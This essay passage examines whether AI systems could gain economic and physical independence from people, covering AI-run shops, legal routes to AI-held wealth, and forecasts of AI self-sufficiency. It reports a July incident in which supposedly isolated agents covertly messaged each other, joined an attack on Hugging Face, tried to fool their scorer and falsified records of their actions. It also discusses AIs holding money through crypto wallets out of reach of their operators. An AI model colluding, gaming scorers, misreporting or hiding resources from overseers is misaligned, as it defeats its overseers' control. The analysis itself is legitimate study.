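Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, shows that an AI can appear more independent than it is. The start-up Andon Labs opened the shop in 2026 with an AI called Luna as manager. The shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner", and Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop. But SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people helped to sign the lease and get permits, and that Andon Labs employs and pays the staff. Luna also could not sue to recover the money if Andon Labs emptied the shop's account.

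Companies can own property, however, and a company's managers can let an AI make all its decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law might even let a person set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must do whatever a particular AI decides, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. This is largely untested, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for about three months. It would be easier for an AI to find a human owner who signed whatever it gave him, but that owner could keep the profits, and the AI would have no legal way to stop him.

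A trust would also leave an AI dependent on others. The trustee, who must be a person or organisation, legally owns the property and must use it for someone's benefit or, in some places, for a stated purpose. Someone might leave money in trust to keep an AI running, much as people leave money for the care of a pet. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that purpose. Even if it did, the AI would need the trustee to pay its bills and someone else to complain if the trustee stopped.

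A cryptocurrency wallet comes closest to giving an AI control of money without a human owner. Whoever has the wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, regardless of who legally owns it, and software can create a wallet in seconds without proving its identity. But anyone who can read the AI's files, usually including its operator, can copy the key. Most landlords and electricity companies also want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency generally check who their customers are, so an AI with a large amount of cryptocurrency could still struggle to buy a factory.

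Legislators could remove these obstacles by giving AIs property rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose. Until then, an AI can hold much wealth only if people help it, or at least don't examine its activities closely.

### AI systems in business

An AI would also have to earn the money. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested this by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and posed as its wholesaler.

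Claudius, an AI system running a shop, lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind instead of accepting. It sold metal cubes at a loss. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. A system that could not keep to a pricing policy for a week would have had great difficulty carrying out a secret plan over several years.

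Newer models did much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, which could keep customer records, see what each item had cost and compare suppliers with a web browser. The business expanded to New York and London, and by the end it had few loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before giving a quote.

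Adding an AI "chief executive" helped much less. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Neither AI noticed that the onion contract they were about to make was of a kind that has been illegal in the United States since 1958. People also had to deliver the goods and step in when customers tricked the AIs. Claudius could not pay suppliers because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase.

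These businesses were tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 for the seven vending machines it was running. Its 2026 experiments gave AIs more money and more freedom. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), an AI agent called Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna designed the shop and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day.

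After four months, the shop had lost $62,000, according to a New York Times article cited in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent for that time would account for $30,000 of the loss. Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. When an employee asked for an advance on her wages, Luna offered to send the money from an account it did not have.

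Andon Labs also put an AI called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Without help, Mona advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers (Fortune, 2026). It found spending the budget sensibly harder. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in about its first month the café took $5,700 and spent over $16,000, some of it on setting up. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs thought it had forgotten its earlier orders because they no longer fitted into the text the model could consider at once.

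In November, the café still wasn't profitable. Most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in. By then Mona was using a newer model from OpenAI. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food in the summer because some was going to waste, and that hungry customers walked out as a result. As in Christiano's story, the AI improved a figure it could measure at the expense of what its owners wanted.

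These results are only weak evidence that AI systems couldn't compete, because a boutique and a café are difficult businesses for an AI to run. Many boutiques and cafés run by people also fail, and Andon Labs' founders did not expect theirs to make much money. An AI trying to get rich would more likely sell software or do other remote work, which requires no shop rent or perishable stock. The cost of running Mona should also fall quickly if AI prices keep dropping as they have.

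Some of these failures might not affect a misaligned AI. Anthropic suspects that its AI shopkeeper gave too much away because it had learned to be helpful, and an AI that cared only about its balance would not have that problem. Forgetting what it had ordered would still hurt such an AI as much as it hurt Mona, and so would ignorance of the law.

Few AIs yet work for long without supervision in any business. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports a study by economists at Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards. They reasoned that AIs working by themselves would be as active on Sundays as on other days. But Sunday's share of the weekly AI use they tracked fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of card payments. This suggests that employees start most of the work, though the number of independent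 agents could still be growing if total use is rising faster on weekdays.

### How well copies work together

A single AI shopkeeper, however good, would not threaten humanity's position. Karnofsky's argument depends on millions of copies acting together, and the July incident is the best evidence so far that this could happen. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had already been using the message board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

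Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, but they quickly divided up the work. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of theirs on. When METR examined 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own chances of passing their tests. METR thinks the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time.

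The group was also inefficient. Agents duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination had helped. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. They had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but much of their effort rested on a mistaken belief that the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up such a check. Hundreds of similar agents can share a false belief as easily as a discovery, much as Claudius and its chief executive shared blind spots.

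### When copies might compete with each other

The July agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Many of them had impossible tasks and faced the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one would work for all, and the discoverer lost nothing by sharing it. Sharing money is different, because $700,000 divided among 700 agents is only $1,000 each, and every new partner reduces the others' shares. Even the volunteers for risky experiments often had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents near the end of their runs, and told at least one that it had already spoiled its chance of passing.

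Whether copies of an AI system cooperate over scarce resources depends on their goals. If every copy has the goal of increasing the number of paperclips in the world, it makes no difference which copy makes them, so the copies can pool their resources. If each copy's goal is a high score on its own task, two copies that need the same server are rivals, even though their software is identical. A company that trained its AI to win customers might therefore produce copies that undercut one another when they work for different shops.

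Copies of one model can also work against each other just because different people are using them. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's tests, to search about 1,300 transcripts for signs that agents had falsified records of their own actions. It found clear evidence in at least 96 and missed some cases, which METR attributes mostly to the tampering being hard to follow. So copies of the model exposed other agents when given that task, despite an inclination to help them.

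All the July agents came from a single developer, so the incident is little evidence of whether AIs from OpenAI, Google and a Chinese company would unite. These companies train their AIs separately and for customers who compete. The AIs might still make deals, as rival companies do, but each would have to worry that another would report the plan to humans in exchange for something it wanted. This worry would matter less if most of the world's AI came from one model, because ten million copies with the same goal would be a large population even without other companies' AIs.

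### What AI still needs from people

An AI competitor could do without robots for a long time by hiring people, as Luna and Mona did, but it would still depend on people being willing to work for it. In January 2026, Cotra, who wrote the "biological anchors" report, proposed AI self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than AGI. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

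No existing AI system is close to being able to compete on its own account. Data centres need electricity, so someone has to operate and repair power stations and the grid. To add or replace chips, someone has to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto them with lithography machines and put up buildings to house the finished chips. Each of these steps uses tools and materials from other industries.

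If a tenth of the remaining chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, about half would be left after six and a half years. If the computing power each AI copy needed halved every year through better software, the number of copies would still grow by 80% a year until the improvements ran out. The electricity supply would probably fail long before most of the chips did, because power stations cannot run for long without fuel and maintenance.

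*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* compares forecasts by Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy Lee of when a self-sufficient AI population could exist. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects the companies that make AI, chips and chip-making machines to automate their own work as soon as they can, because this would make them faster and cheaper, and she doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never will.

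Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra, like Binder, thinks that humanoid robots mainly lack good control. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when it is cut, while a robot with a worn-out elbow motor has to go back to the factory. He mentions a company whose small delivery robots worked well on a university campus six years ago. It has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

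Much depends on when robot production starts growing rapidly. If manufacturers made 10,000 useful humanoids in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made roughly 10 million after ten years. If each robot lasted only two years, about three quarters would still be working, because most would be new. If each lasted only a week, about 100,000 would still be working. So moderately fragile robots would hardly delay self-sufficiency, but very fragile ones could prevent it. Cotra's forecast is plausible if this doubling starts soon with robots that are good enough. Lee expects that going from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of robots will take 10 to 20 years, and doesn't think anyone has the prototype yet.

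Know-how might be another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories than for the many obscure suppliers they depend on, where there is less to gain from automation. She expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps.

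AIs might also not need robots. Cotra thinks a highly intelligent system could direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find some such method but thinks it could take decades. There is no trend to extrapolate for this, so the possibility mainly makes both forecasts more uncertain, rather than supporting either one.

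AIs that could direct unskilled workers would need fewer human experts long before they could do without people entirely. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise operated a robot dog. The team with Claude's help got more done, and worked faster, than the team without it. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people accepted the arrangement. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because the work is spread across every mine, forest and telephone pole the economy depends on.

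Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and would like someone to measure that number and track how it falls. At $100,000 a year each, ten million workers would cost $1 trillion a year, and any large group of them could go on strike. A thousand workers would cost only $100 million a year. An AI population that needed so few could easily pay or perhaps threaten them, and would no longer depend much on whether the rest of humanity was willing to work.
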